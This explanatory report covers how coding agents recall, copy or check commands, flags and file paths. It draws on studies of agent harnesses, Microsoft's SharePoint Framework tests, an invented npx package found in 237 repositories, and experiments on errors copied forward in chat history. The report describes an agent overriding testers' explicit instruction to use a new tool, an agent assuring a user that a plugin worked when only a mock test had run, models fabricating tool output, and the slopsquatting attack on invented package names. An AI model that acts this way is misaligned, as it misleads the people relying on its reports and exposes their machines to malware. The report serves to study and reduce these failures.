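# How coding agents recall, copy and check commands, flags and file paths

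## What it means for a coding agent to recall, copy or check a command

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files and run commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project, changes code, runs programs and then writes a self-report, a message about what it did. Many of the strings it writes have to be exact: commands, flags (options such as `--verbose` that change what a command does), parameter values and file paths. They can't be reworded the way prose can, because a paraphrased file path leads to a different file or to none.

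An agent can recall such a string from training, copy it from text already in its session, or check it against a record, a file or a fresh run. The difference matters when these sources disagree, as they do in the following invented example. An agent on a machine-learning project trains a model with this command:

```
python train.py --lr 3e-4 --out runs/a7
```

The flag `--lr` sets the learning rate, which controls how large a step training takes at each update, and `--out` names the folder for the results. Forty turns later (a turn here is one round of model output and tool results) the agent writes a README, the file that introduces a project to newcomers. Under the instructions for repeating the training run, it puts:

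```
python train.py --learning-rate 1e-4 --out runs/a7
```

The line in the README has the right folder, but the flag is spelled differently and the value is a third of the one the agent used. Nothing in the README marks the line as doubtful.

### The agent loop

Where the wrong line could have come from depends on who writes what during a session. The software around the model is the harness: it runs the model's tool calls, returns the results and controls what text the model receives. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the cycle for Codex, and other agents work in much the same way. For the training run it looks like this:

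1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives as input: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and the history so far.
2. The model writes either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request to run a command or to read or edit a file. Here it writes a call to the shell tool, with the training command as the argument.
3. The harness runs the command and collects what the program prints.
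4. The harness adds the call and its result to the context and sends everything to the model again.

The cycle stops when the model writes a message with no tool call. It takes little code to implement. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) presents Ark, a small agent for teaching and research whose entire loop is 18 lines of Python. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source harnesses and found that seven use this plain cycle as their main control structure, while several others embed it in a larger workflow.

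Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model writes its reasoning, the text of each tool call and the closing message, while the harness supplies file contents, program output and error messages. Codex gives the model's request the type `function_call` and the harness's response the type `function_call_output`, and links the two with a shared identifier.

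Both kinds of text reach the model in one stream, though, and a model can write a "result" that no tool produced. Ark's instructions forbid the model from including an "Observation", the field for a tool's output, in its reply. Models sometimes include one anyway, so Ark rejects any such reply, asks once for a corrected version and ends the session if the correction also fails. The same instructions tell the model not to invent paths and to use only those that tools have returned or that already appear in the history.

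The log is the harness's record of the tool calls made and the results returned. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the log in OpenHands, an open-source agent, as a list of unchangeable events to which new events can only be added. Each event has an identifier, a time and a source, and calls and results are separate types. Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result to a file on disk, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. That file also holds the agent's prose, so only part of it is a log in the strict sense. For example, the entry for a test command, with its output, is the harness's record that the tests ran, while a sentence in which the agent reports running them is the model's own text.

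The context can come to differ from the log. Every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can process in one request, and a long session can exceed it. The harness then uses compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version and may drop an exact flag or path. Rombaut counted seven strategies for this. Ark uses a cruder method, resending only the four most recent steps and a summary that lists the files read, the searches made and whether the tests have run. In an agent built that way, the training command from forty turns ago would not be in the context, so the agent would have to look it up or recall it instead of copying it from the original call.

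Some text also enters the context without a tool call. An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds project conventions and build or test commands, and the harness loads it into every session. People usually write these files, which can go out of date. A memory note is a fact that the agent saved in an earlier session. When a session starts, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, whichever comes first. Either source can contain a command that nobody has run in the current session, so the current log has no evidence that it works.

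When a program ends, it returns an exit status, a number that is zero if the program succeeded. An agent can use it to detect a crash or a rejected flag, but it is much weaker evidence that the command did what the user wanted, because a training run with the wrong learning rate also returns zero. An action that has the wrong effect but raises no error is called a silent failure. Pipes can also hide crashes. If the agent runs `python train.py | tee train.txt` to save the output while displaying it, a typical shell returns the status of `tee` by default, so a crashed training run is reported as a success.

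### One README line, three possible sources

Recall means producing a string from patterns learned in training, with no source for it in the context. Public training scripts often use `--learning-rate`, and 1e-4 is a common value, so the model could plausibly have recalled both. The folder name `runs/a7` is arbitrary, so the model almost certainly copied it from the session. The README line probably combines a recalled flag and value with a copied path.

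Copying means reproducing a string that is already in the context, whoever wrote it. Suppose the agent drafted a plan with a learning rate of 1e-3, then used 3e-4 in the run. If it copies the README's command from the draft instead of the original tool call, the command will be wrong even though the copy is exact.

Checking a string means comparing it with a log, a file, a program's help text or a fresh run before relying on it. Here the agent would search the log for the call to `train.py` and use what it finds.

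| Source of the line | What the README gives |
|---|---|
| Recall of the flag and value | `python train.py --learning-rate 1e-4 --out runs/a7` |
| Copying from the early draft | `python train.py --lr 1e-3 --out runs/a7` |
| Reading the log | `python train.py --lr 3e-4 --out runs/a7` |

The three lines differ only because of how the example is set up. If the draft had contained `--learning-rate 1e-4`, copying would have produced the same line as recall. Recall could also have produced the right command by luck, since 3e-4 is a popular learning rate too.

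Experiments on question answering support this, although they used ordinary language models rather than agents. Yu, Xing and colleagues argue in *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) that when a document in the prompt overlaps with the training data, reading it and remembering it can give indistinguishable answers. They tested nine open models on Wikipedia passages, some old enough to be in the training data and some too recent. Measures based on the probability of the text barely separated the two groups, scoring 0.55 to 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A comparison of the models' internal activations with and without the passage scored 0.71 to 0.95. That method detects earlier exposure to a passage, but it does not establish whether a particular answer came from memory or from the prompt.

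Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether a name came from the prompt or from the model's memory by making only one source available. They either deleted from a passage a name that the model could recall, or left in a name that it could not. A small classifier using the model's activations scored up to 0.96 out of 1 at telling the two cases apart, while classifiers given only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the method needs access to a model's internals, which someone reading a README does not have. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that all the methods it tested for tracing an answer back to passages in the prompt performed near chance at separating context from trained knowledge, so they are not a ready substitute.

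Models also have no fixed preference between copying and recall that a user could learn and allow for. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. An answer of "London" counts as copying and "Warsaw" as recall. Larger models tended to recall more, but rewording the question alone could change a model's rate of recall by tens of percentage points. A fluent passage elaborating the false claim raised copying in every model. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) could switch three small models between copying and recall by adding a fixed pattern to their activations. Pushing a model towards copying took a weaker intervention than pushing it back towards recall. These experiments used short factual questions, which are very different from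 a forty-turn coding session, but they give little reason to assume that a model will use a flag just because it appears in the context.

Checking leaves a record for anyone who audits the agent later. The README line looks the same whether or not the agent checked it, but checking adds a log entry in which the agent opened a file or searched its earlier calls. That entry does not prove that the agent used what it found. If there is no such entry, the string came from recall or from text already in the context.

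### Valid and faithful

A command is valid if it works in the present environment and faithful if it matches what the agent ran, according to the log. The README example could fail either test, both or neither, depending on what the line contains and what `train.py` accepts.

| | Valid: works now | Not valid: fails now |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful: matches the log** | The README gives `--lr 3e-4`, and the script still accepts it. | The README gives `--lr 3e-4`, but the agent has since moved `train.py` to another folder. |
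| **Not faithful: differs from the log** | The README gives `--learning-rate 1e-4`, and the script accepts both spellings of the flag. | The README gives `--learning-rate 1e-4`, and the script accepts only `--lr`. |

The command in the bottom-left cell causes readers the most trouble. It runs and exits with status zero, but it trains the model at a third of the original learning rate, so someone trying to reproduce the work may spend days looking for the discrepancy elsewhere. In the bottom-right cell, the script rejects the flag within a second, so the reader at least learns that the README is wrong. The top-right cell holds a stale command, which was correct when the agent ran it but no longer works.

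Faithfulness applies to reported results as well as commands. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran an initialisation test with a mock client, a stand-in for the real one. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The agent had run the test, but the log showed only that initialisation finished with the mock client.

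Brink and colleagues use a related pair of terms for chat models: faithfulness errors, where a model misuses the text it received, and factuality errors, where its internal knowledge is wrong. The parallel is loose because an agent can copy its own mistaken draft exactly from its context and still produce a command that is unfaithful to the log.

### What a check costs

Looking up every string would slow an agent down, because every tool call adds at least one round trip between model and harness. Anthropic recommends skipping the call when the model can answer from training alone. That is sensible for `git status`, which is the same on millions of machines, but riskier for the flags of a script that exists in one project.

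Each model call processes the conversation accumulated so far, as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out, so a late check costs more than an early one. If the README agent has 60,000 tokens of history, even a log search that returns a single line means processing those 60,000 tokens again. Prompt caching, which reuses earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt, lowers the price but not the number of tokens.

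Tool calls add little overhead in small projects. Ark averaged 7.1 tool calls and 23.5 seconds per task on ten toy maintenance tasks, or roughly three seconds per call. The overhead is greater in larger repositories. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) measured a simple agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, and found that reading operations took 76.1% of all tokens. But *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the billed cost by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns diagnosing the gaps and reading the missing text again.

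More checking does not reliably improve an agent's work either. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) measured eight models on the same benchmark. Token use varied up to thirtyfold between runs of the same task, and accuracy peaked at intermediate token use, according to the summary in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026). Rombaut cites an experiment in which prompts for more or fewer agent-written tests changed outcomes by at most 2.6 percentage points. These figures measure whether an agent fixed a bug, so they may understate the value of looking up a command for a README, which a benchmark's tests would never cover.

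The choice of check matters. Rerunning the training command could take hours and might overwrite the results in `runs/a7`. Running `python train.py --help` usually takes seconds and, if the script has ordinary help text, lists the flags it accepts, but doesn't show which learning rate the agent used. The log records that value but doesn't show whether the script still accepts the command.

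## Commands recalled from training: a SharePoint generator and an invented npx package

A command that a model recalls from training can be out of date, or it can be one that never existed. In 2026, Microsoft documented an agent that kept typing an old SharePoint command. The same year, a security researcher traced an invented package name through more than two hundred code repositories.

### The SharePoint generator

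Developers extend SharePoint, Microsoft's platform for company intranets, with the SharePoint Framework (SPFx). For years, they scaffolded new projects (created the initial folders, configuration and sample code) with the command `yo @microsoft/sharepoint`, which runs a generator built on Yeoman, a general-purpose scaffolding tool. Microsoft has now written a replacement, the SPFx command-line interface (CLI), whose equivalent command is `spfx create`.

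Before the wide release of its new CLI, the SPFx team tested whether coding agents would use it. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) reports that the agent, given a scaffolding task, ignored the new CLI and wrote the Yeoman command from memory. When the testers explicitly told it to use the new tool, it concluded that they were being imprecise and used the old generator anyway. In one evaluation, the model's reasoning included the possibility that a standalone CLI had come out, but the model still chose the established tool as the standard approach.

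Microsoft doesn't name the model, quote the prompts or give the number of runs in its post, so the post shows that the error happens but not how often. The wording of the prompt probably mattered. "The SPFx CLI" can mean any command-line tool for SPFx, including the old one, and Microsoft thinks the name made the problem worse. It advises developers to put the literal command `spfx create` in the prompt.

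The recalled command was also still valid, as far as the release notes show. In the notes for SPFx 1.23.0, Microsoft offered the new CLI as a preview, scheduled its general release for June 2026, and described work on security warnings that appear when developers install the Yeoman generator. On its *SharePoint Framework CLI* page, Microsoft describes the new tool as a replacement for the "legacy" generator but includes a caution about pre-release software. It is defensible for an agent to pick the generator when nobody has mentioned an alternative, but overruling a user who has named the new CLI is much harder to defend, especially as `npm view @microsoft/spfx-cli` would have shown within seconds that the package exists.

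A decision early in the task may explain why the agent didn't look. According to Microsoft's *How AI coding agents actually use your technology* (2026), the model either starts work or calls a tool for more information, and it tends to start work if the task looks simple and the training data covered the technology well. An old tool with a decade of tutorials is a bad case because the model has plenty of material to recall, all of which predates the replacement.

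A later experiment suggests that small cues can affect this decision. Microsoft (2026) gave agents the same breaking upgrade under two version numbers, 2.0.0 and 1.4.3. By convention, a jump to 2.0.0 indicates incompatible changes, while 1.4.3 means only small fixes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked the upgrade in all ten runs when it was labelled 2.0.0, and in two when it was labelled 1.4.3. The agent could do the check in both conditions but usually did so only when the label indicated a risk, which a familiar scaffolding command does not.

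### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft's first recommendation was to put the new command into the agent's context through an instruction file or a similar extension, along with an explicit instruction not to use the old one. The June post overstates the effect when it says that information in the context "overrides training data", since it also describes an agent that received an explicit instruction and still followed its training.

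Microsoft's follow-up, *Behind SPFx Dev Skills* (2026), measured how an agent handled a different task, upgrading an existing project from SPFx 1.21.1 to 1.22.2. The team ran GitHub Copilot Chat with Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times in each condition. One condition added a skill (instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work) telling the agent to verify SPFx facts in official documentation. Another added both the skill and context7, a tool for fetching documentation. In the last, the team told the agent to use the CLI for Microsoft 365, an existing program, separate from the SPFx CLI, that works out every change an upgrade needs.

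| Help given to the agent | Dependency checks passed | Configuration checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 50 | 38 of 85 |
| Skill: verify facts in official documentation | 40 of 50 | 46 of 85 |
| The same skill and context7 | 39 of 50 | 47 of 85 |
| Instruction to use the CLI for Microsoft 365 | 50 of 50 | 83 of 85 |

All five projects in the first row built and ran, so a developer looking only for errors would have accepted them. Checking the documentation helped a little, though the agent never called context7 in three of the five runs where it was available. The large gain came from handing the work to a program that already contained the exact changes, so the model had much less to recall.

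The agent didn't find that program on its own, even though the release notes mentioned it. In Microsoft's *Your agent already has a plan* (2026), a clearer tip with the exact command got the agent to use the program in one run out of five. The team then added a warning that editing `package.json`, the file listing a project's dependencies, would by itself break the build, and the agent used the program in all five runs. Microsoft's explanation is that the agent plans before it reads the page, so it treats a tip as optional but has to respond to a statement that the plan will fail.

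In the September account, the warning got the agent to use the program in all five runs only after the team removed a link to a detailed manual upgrade guide. When they put the guide back, use of the program fell to zero. The agent apparently needed a reason to drop its plan, and also needed not to have ready-made instructions for continuing with it. Microsoft therefore rewrote the guide to explain the changes and tell readers to apply them with the program. With the warning and the new guide, the agent used the program in all five runs and passed all 85 configuration checks.

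Microsoft published these documentation changes and released a preview of SPFx Dev Skills, which covers project creation as well as upgrades. Microsoft has tested only the upgrade guidance. Whether agents now scaffold new projects with `spfx create` is still unknown.

### An npx command for a package that did not exist

The Yeoman command ran, but `npx react-codeshift` could not have run before January 2026 because no package of that name existed. npx runs packages from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code, first downloading any that are not on the machine. Anyone can register an unused name on npm.

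Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, was searching GitHub for npx commands that pointed to missing packages. He recounts in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that `react-codeshift` kept turning up. He registered the name on 14 January 2026, before an attacker could, and published an empty package under it. By then, 237 repositories referred to `react-codeshift`.

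He traced them all to one commit of 17 October 2025, which added 47 model-written skills to a public collection. At least two of them told agents to run `npx react-codeshift` with file paths that looked like those of real code-conversion tools. Eriksen thinks the model merged the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift`, a general tool for rewriting JavaScript, and `react-codemod`, which holds conversions for the React library. Nobody has the log of the session that produced the skills, so he is inferring this from the names, but the inference is convincing.

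Nearly all the repositories were forks (GitHub copies of a whole project), including about a hundred that kept the file at its original path. One user copied the file into more than 30 repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese. Eriksen found no major projects among them. The figure of 237 therefore mostly measures how often people copied a file without testing its commands, and is weak evidence of how often models invent this name.

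Eriksen's evidence that agents ran the command is weaker than his post suggests. His empty package received about 74 downloads on the first day, which he attributes to registry mirrors and security scanners, and then between one and four a day. Such placeholder packages normally fall to zero after the first day, so he thinks the later downloads came from agents following the skill. That is plausible, but the chart shows only twelve downloads over five further days, and a download count can't distinguish an agent from a person who pasted the command from the file.

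One model produced the name from training, and any agent that later loaded the skill only had to copy it. Until someone registered the name, running the command would have failed with an error. After that, npx had a package to install, and if an attacker had registered the name first, the command would have silently infected the machine that ran it.

### How often models invent package names

Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. The attacker registers a name that models are known to invent, then waits for someone to install it. Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models from 2023 and 2024 invented package names, using 576,000 code samples. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of their package references and open models invented 21.7%.

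*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the measurement in April 2026 with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered about 40,000 programming questions, and Churilov checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of package mentions were invented. DeepSeek, the only open model in the test, did not have the high rates of earlier open models, but the best result overall was no better than the best in 2024.

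These figures replace higher ones from earlier versions of the same paper, in which Churilov counted some correct import lines as invented. In Python, the name a program imports can differ from the name a developer installs. For example, code that says `import yaml` needs the package `PyYAML`. A model does make an error, however, if it writes the import name in an install command.

All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. This seems rare so far. About six months later, real packages existed under 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

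A lookup in the registry catches only names that nobody has taken. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a developer's own machine and found that half of the invented names already existed on PyPI, Python's registry, as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Churilov counts a name as real if a package with that name existed when the model wrote it, so his rates leave out cases where the model names an existing but wrong package. His rates also come from models answering in a single reply. He excludes agents that can search, which could catch many of these errors if they checked.

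### Why rare names and flags go wrong

A model can learn spelling and grammar from other examples because they follow patterns, but a script author's choice between `--out`, `--output` and `--save-dir` often follows none, so a model that hasn't seen the answer can't work it out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call such choices arbitrary facts and prove a lower limit on how often a base model gets them wrong. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant.

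The limit depends on the share *s* of training examples whose question appears exactly once. With at least 99% probability,

```
error rate  ≥  s  −  2/W  −  (35 + 6 ln N)/√N  −  δ
```

Here *N* is the number of training examples and *W* is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that fall among the answers the model rates as likely. Ordinary training on text prediction tends to keep this difference small.

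Suppose the training data contain 100 million examples such as "which flag sets the output folder in this tool?", and 20 million of them each concern a flag that appears in no other example. Then *s* is 0.20. If every question has 1,000 plausible wrong answers, the second term is 0.002, and the third is (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore get at least 18.3% of such questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated method would have an error rate of at most about 20.1% with these numbers, so the lower bound could not be raised much. The bound is looser for small collections. With one million examples and the same *s*, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum drops to 8%.

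The 20% here is a share of training examples, which can differ greatly from the share of flags. If a tool has 100 flags, 20 seen once and 80 seen ten times each, the flags seen once account for 20 of the 820 examples, so *s* is only 2.4%. This share is an estimate, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, of how often the next question will concern a flag that was missing from training, and the model can only guess on those questions. The theorem doesn't imply that the model fails on the flags it saw once, since it might memorise all of them.

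Churilov's results loosely fit this. The models he tested invented 2.3% to 3.1% of package names on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and 4.8% to 5.4% on questions written by a model, which are probably less like the training text. But five models agreed on 104 wrong names, which would be unlikely if they were guessing blindly. Churilov suggests that they learned from the same misleading tutorials or applied the same naming conventions too broadly. The invented name `react-codeshift` also combines familiar parts.

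Patterns can also make recall accurate. In the SPFx upgrade tests, the agent wrote the full web address of the release notes without searching, because Microsoft had used the same format for years. The theorem doesn't apply to strings that a model can predict from such a pattern.

The theorem doesn't explain the SharePoint error either. `yo @microsoft/sharepoint` appeared in training thousands of times, and the theorem assumes that the right answer stays the same. A model could recall every flag in its training data perfectly and still choose a tool that its makers have replaced.

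### Guessing, abstaining and looking up

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated, and δ becomes large enough to cancel the bound. Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models. They largely blame the errors that persist in finished assistants on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's guess at a flag has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none, so training for high scores favours guessing. If tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and abstaining would be better.

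Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this all-or-nothing grading, including SWE-bench, where a coding agent's patch either passes the tests or fails.

The argument explains less about a coding agent than about a chatbot, because the agent can also run `train.py --help` and read the answer. The theorem's limit applies to a model that has only its training examples to go on, and the help text is new information. All-or-nothing grading doesn't favour guessing over looking up, because a lookup can only raise the chance of a point unless the agent is short of time or tokens. The grading can therefore explain why an agent is reluctant to stop and say that it doesn't know a flag, but it doesn't explain the SharePoint agent well, since that agent could have checked with almost no effort. Early confidence in a familiar plan, as Microsoft describes it, explains that case better. Kalai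 and colleagues warn that search alone won't stop models from guessing, because the same grading rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

### Supplying the documentation

Giving a model the manual is an obvious remedy when it lacks the right parameter names. Vaidya, Patwardhan and Kundu (2025) tried this in *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?* with `pwquality.conf`, a Linux file that sets rules for new passwords through lines such as `minlen=8`. They asked several chat models to turn plain-English password policies into the matching file, with and without the official documentation. They ran each prompt five times.

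With the documentation, DeepSeek, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 invented slightly fewer parameters, while Cohere's model, Gemini and o3-mini invented more. Only o3-mini produced more correct settings. For the other models, accuracy stayed level or fell.

This is a weaker test of documentation than it first appears, because the prompt only linked to the manual, and a chat model that can't open links would have received only the web address. The models are also older than the agents in Microsoft's tests, which could fetch pages and improved somewhat when told to verify facts. The study does show that pointing a model to a source doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

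The effect of an error in this file depends on its type. Linux ignores a parameter that doesn't exist, such as the invented `check_userpass`, and enforces the rest. Vaidya and colleagues therefore treat a file with a few invented lines as equivalent to one without them. The system does behave the same way, but an administrator who reads an invented line may believe that a rule is in force when it isn't. An invalid value for a real parameter does more damage. If `minlen` is set to text instead of a number, the system ignores the whole file and uses its defaults. One model, Bloom, returned only blank files, which also leave the defaults in place. It invented nothing, was perfectly consistent and scored fairly well on accuracy, but it had in effect abstained every time and would have been useless to an administrator.

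Even when the model has the manual in its context and writes the right flag, it may not have used the manual. Its output gives little indication of whether it did. When Yu and colleagues removed every output-based measure from their detector, the score changed by less than 0.01 on average, so nearly all of the useful signal was in the models' internal activations. Even that signal disappeared on another dataset, where scores of 0.48 to 0.55 were no better than guessing.

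A more practical test is to change the document and watch what the agent does. Microsoft's team did this by serving the agent altered copies of their pages. Only the runs showed whether a page affected the command, since all four wordings of a tip might have looked like good documentation. To test a single flag, a developer could rename it in a test copy of the script and its manual. If the agent keeps typing the old name, it is working from memory.

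## Earlier replies copied forward: experiments that remove or corrupt a model's own history

If an agent recalls a wrong flag and writes it into a plan, it can repeat the mistake later just by copying the flag from its context. Researchers have studied this mostly in chat models and on synthetic tasks. They delete a model's earlier replies or plant errors in them, then measure how later replies change.

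### How a transformer copies a file path

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which write text one token at a time. For each new token, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, using information that components called attention heads bring in from earlier positions in the context. One kind, the induction head, does the simplest form of copying. If the current token appeared earlier, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and makes it more likely to come next (Godey and Artzi, 2026, *Copy-Paste Language Models*).

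Suppose the context contains `runs/a7` from the training command, and the model splits it into the tokens `runs`, `/` and `a7`. The agent now begins to write the path again:

1. The model has just written `runs`. An induction head finds the earlier `runs`.
2. The head attends to the token after it, `/`, and raises that token's probability.
3. The model writes `/`, and the same search now leads to `a7`.

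A real coding session contains many slashes, so an attention head that matched only one token would often promote the wrong continuation. Models divide this matching among several heads. Godey and Artzi counted 13 to 15 induction heads in standard models with 1.7 billion parameters.

This operation doesn't test whether the earlier text was true. The head promotes `a7` in the same way whether the path came from a tool result, the user or a draft in which the agent made it up. Other parts of the model can promote a different token, but their effect has to outweigh the head's.

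Exact copying is also harder for transformers than it looks. Godey and Artzi gave models a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again, so a perfect copier could predict the whole second half. When the two halves together were 2,048 tokens long, a standard 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse than if it had spread its guesses evenly over the vocabulary. They trace the problem largely to the model's output layer, which compresses the training signal before it reaches the rest of the network. Their remedy is a second output component that points at a position in the context. The probability of the next token *v* then becomes

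```
p(v) = (1 − λ) · p_vocab(v) + λ · p_copy(v)
```

Here `p_vocab` is the ordinary prediction, `p_copy` is the share of the pointing on positions containing *v*, and the model sets λ to a value between 0 and 1 at each step. Models with this component and access to the whole context predicted the repeated half almost perfectly. After further training on instructions, the new models also gained 1.2 to 5.1 points on average across tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following. These models are far smaller than those in commercial coding agents, and random tokens are harder to copy than a path made of familiar words, so we can infer little from this result about how often a current agent garbles a path.

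A model can also keep the meaning of a string but lose its exact form. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to repeat a name from a short prompt, using 100 different names. They then stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name, but still let the position that wrote the answer attend to it. Almost half the time, the model gave a different form of the right name, such as "George" for "Orwell". The README's `--learning-rate` could similarly be an inexact copy of `--lr`, although this experiment artificially blocked some of the model's attention and tested only names.

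### Deleting earlier replies

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds from WildChat and ShareLM, two public collections of chats. GPT-5.2 and three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) answered each user message after the first, once with the full history and again with reduced versions of it. GPT-5 then compared the answers in random order and chose a winner or a tie, both for quality and for staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of its judgements and agreed with 74 of the quality verdicts.

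| What the model saw besides the current message | Models with comparable quality | Models comparably on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with each reply cut to a one-sentence summary | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the latest exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with the replies removed | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" here includes even cases where the reduced history did worse, if the gap between the two confidence intervals was no more than ten percentage points. Still, the summaries often did better than the full replies while using much less text. When models could see the full replies, they tended to repeat what they had already covered instead of answering the new question. The summaries also shortened the median answer by about a quarter.

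Deleting earlier replies did the most harm when the user was following up on one. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as self-contained, and responses to these were about as good without the earlier replies. On follow-up messages, GPT-5.2 won only about 30% of comparisons without its earlier replies, and Qwen3-4B about 40%. In one conversation, a user who had asked for citations complained that the second one didn't work, which a model can't interpret without the list. Most requests in a coding session probably concern work already done, so these chats may overstate how much history an agent could do without.

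In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues used the replies saved in the two collections, which GPT-4 and other commercial models had written, rather than the tested models' own replies, despite the paper's title. They also ran a version in which each model saw its own replies. In that version, deleting the replies improved the results of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still gave better answers when their replies were kept. The benefit of deletion therefore depends on the model, and it doesn't simply shrink as models get larger.

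### A parameter carried from UMAP to t-SNE

Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for errors, invented facts or habits of style that spread from one reply to the next. In one of their examples, a user asked GPT-5.2 for a function that plots data with UMAP, a method for drawing data with many dimensions in two. The model's code included this line:

```
metric="jaccard",  # good default for binary label vectors
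```

The Jaccard metric measures how little two sets of labels overlap. Two turns later, the user asked for t-SNE, another method for the same job, and didn't mention a metric. With its earlier code in view, the model wrote:

```
metric="jaccard",  # works well for binary vectors
```

Without its earlier replies, the model left out the parameter, so the library would have used its default. The value and most of the comment almost certainly came from the earlier reply.

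It is less clear whether the copied value is an error. Huang and colleagues call it incompatible with the t-SNE solver in scikit-learn, a Python library, and the judge gave the code 3 out of 10, compared with 8 for the version without it. But the example includes no error message from a run, and a metric that suits binary data can make sense for either method. The model had also adapted the code around the metric to use a different starting layout for any non-Euclidean metric. The two versions pass the number of iterations under different names, `max_iter` and `n_iter`, and the installed version of scikit-learn determines which one works. A coding agent could settle these questions by running both functions.

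In another of their examples, GPT-5.2 wrote code for Vico, an Android library for drawing charts, and imported functions from paths beginning `compose.m3.chart` and `compose.m3.axis`, which don't exist. The user objected and pasted the correct function calls. The model agreed and fixed the function names, but it kept the invented paths in that reply and the next. The user's snippet contained no import lines, so it didn't directly contradict the paths. When the model answered the same message without its earlier code in the context, it wrote the correct paths. It could evidently recall them, but with that code present it seems to have repeated its earlier mistake instead.

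To estimate how common such cases are, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 label 729 of GPT-5.2's replies in 150 conversations. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%) across 59 conversations. In 39 cases GPT-5.2 stuck to an earlier reply instead of following the new instruction, in 30 it reused faulty code, and in 27 it repeated a false fact. The researchers confirmed only a subset by hand, so the rate is rough.

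They also tested whether the length of the history alone caused the errors. For the 96 flagged replies in those three groups, they replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The labelling model found no pollution in any of the new answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the label requires an error carried over from an earlier reply, and random Wikipedia passages contain no such error. Rerunning GPT-5.2 with the original replies would also have shown how many of the errors disappear by chance.

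Math problems provide a firmer test because they have known answers. Huang and colleagues used 103 word problems in which the user reveals one fact per message, a format known to lower accuracy. Removing the model's earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. In one problem, John cuts an 80-foot tree into planks and sells them. When told the height, Qwen3-4B assumed the tree was a cylinder ten inches across and calculated its volume. From that, it calculated the usable volume, then the number of logs, then the number of planks, and concluded that John earns $97.80. Without its earlier replies, it worked from the length alone and reached the correct answer, $96.

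### Errors planted in a running sum

In the plank problem, a wrong number passes from step to step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked whether errors in the history also make a model more likely to commit new ones. Their task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each five-letter word in a set a number between −99 and 99. Each turn supplies one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running sum and replies with the new total.

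Suppose the dictionary contains `cloud` = 14, `bread` = −5 and `stone` = 30. The correct replies are 14, 9 and 39. If the researchers change the second reply in the history to 19, a third reply of 49 still counts as a correct update, because 19 + 30 = 49. The score therefore counts only new errors, not those carried over from earlier replies.

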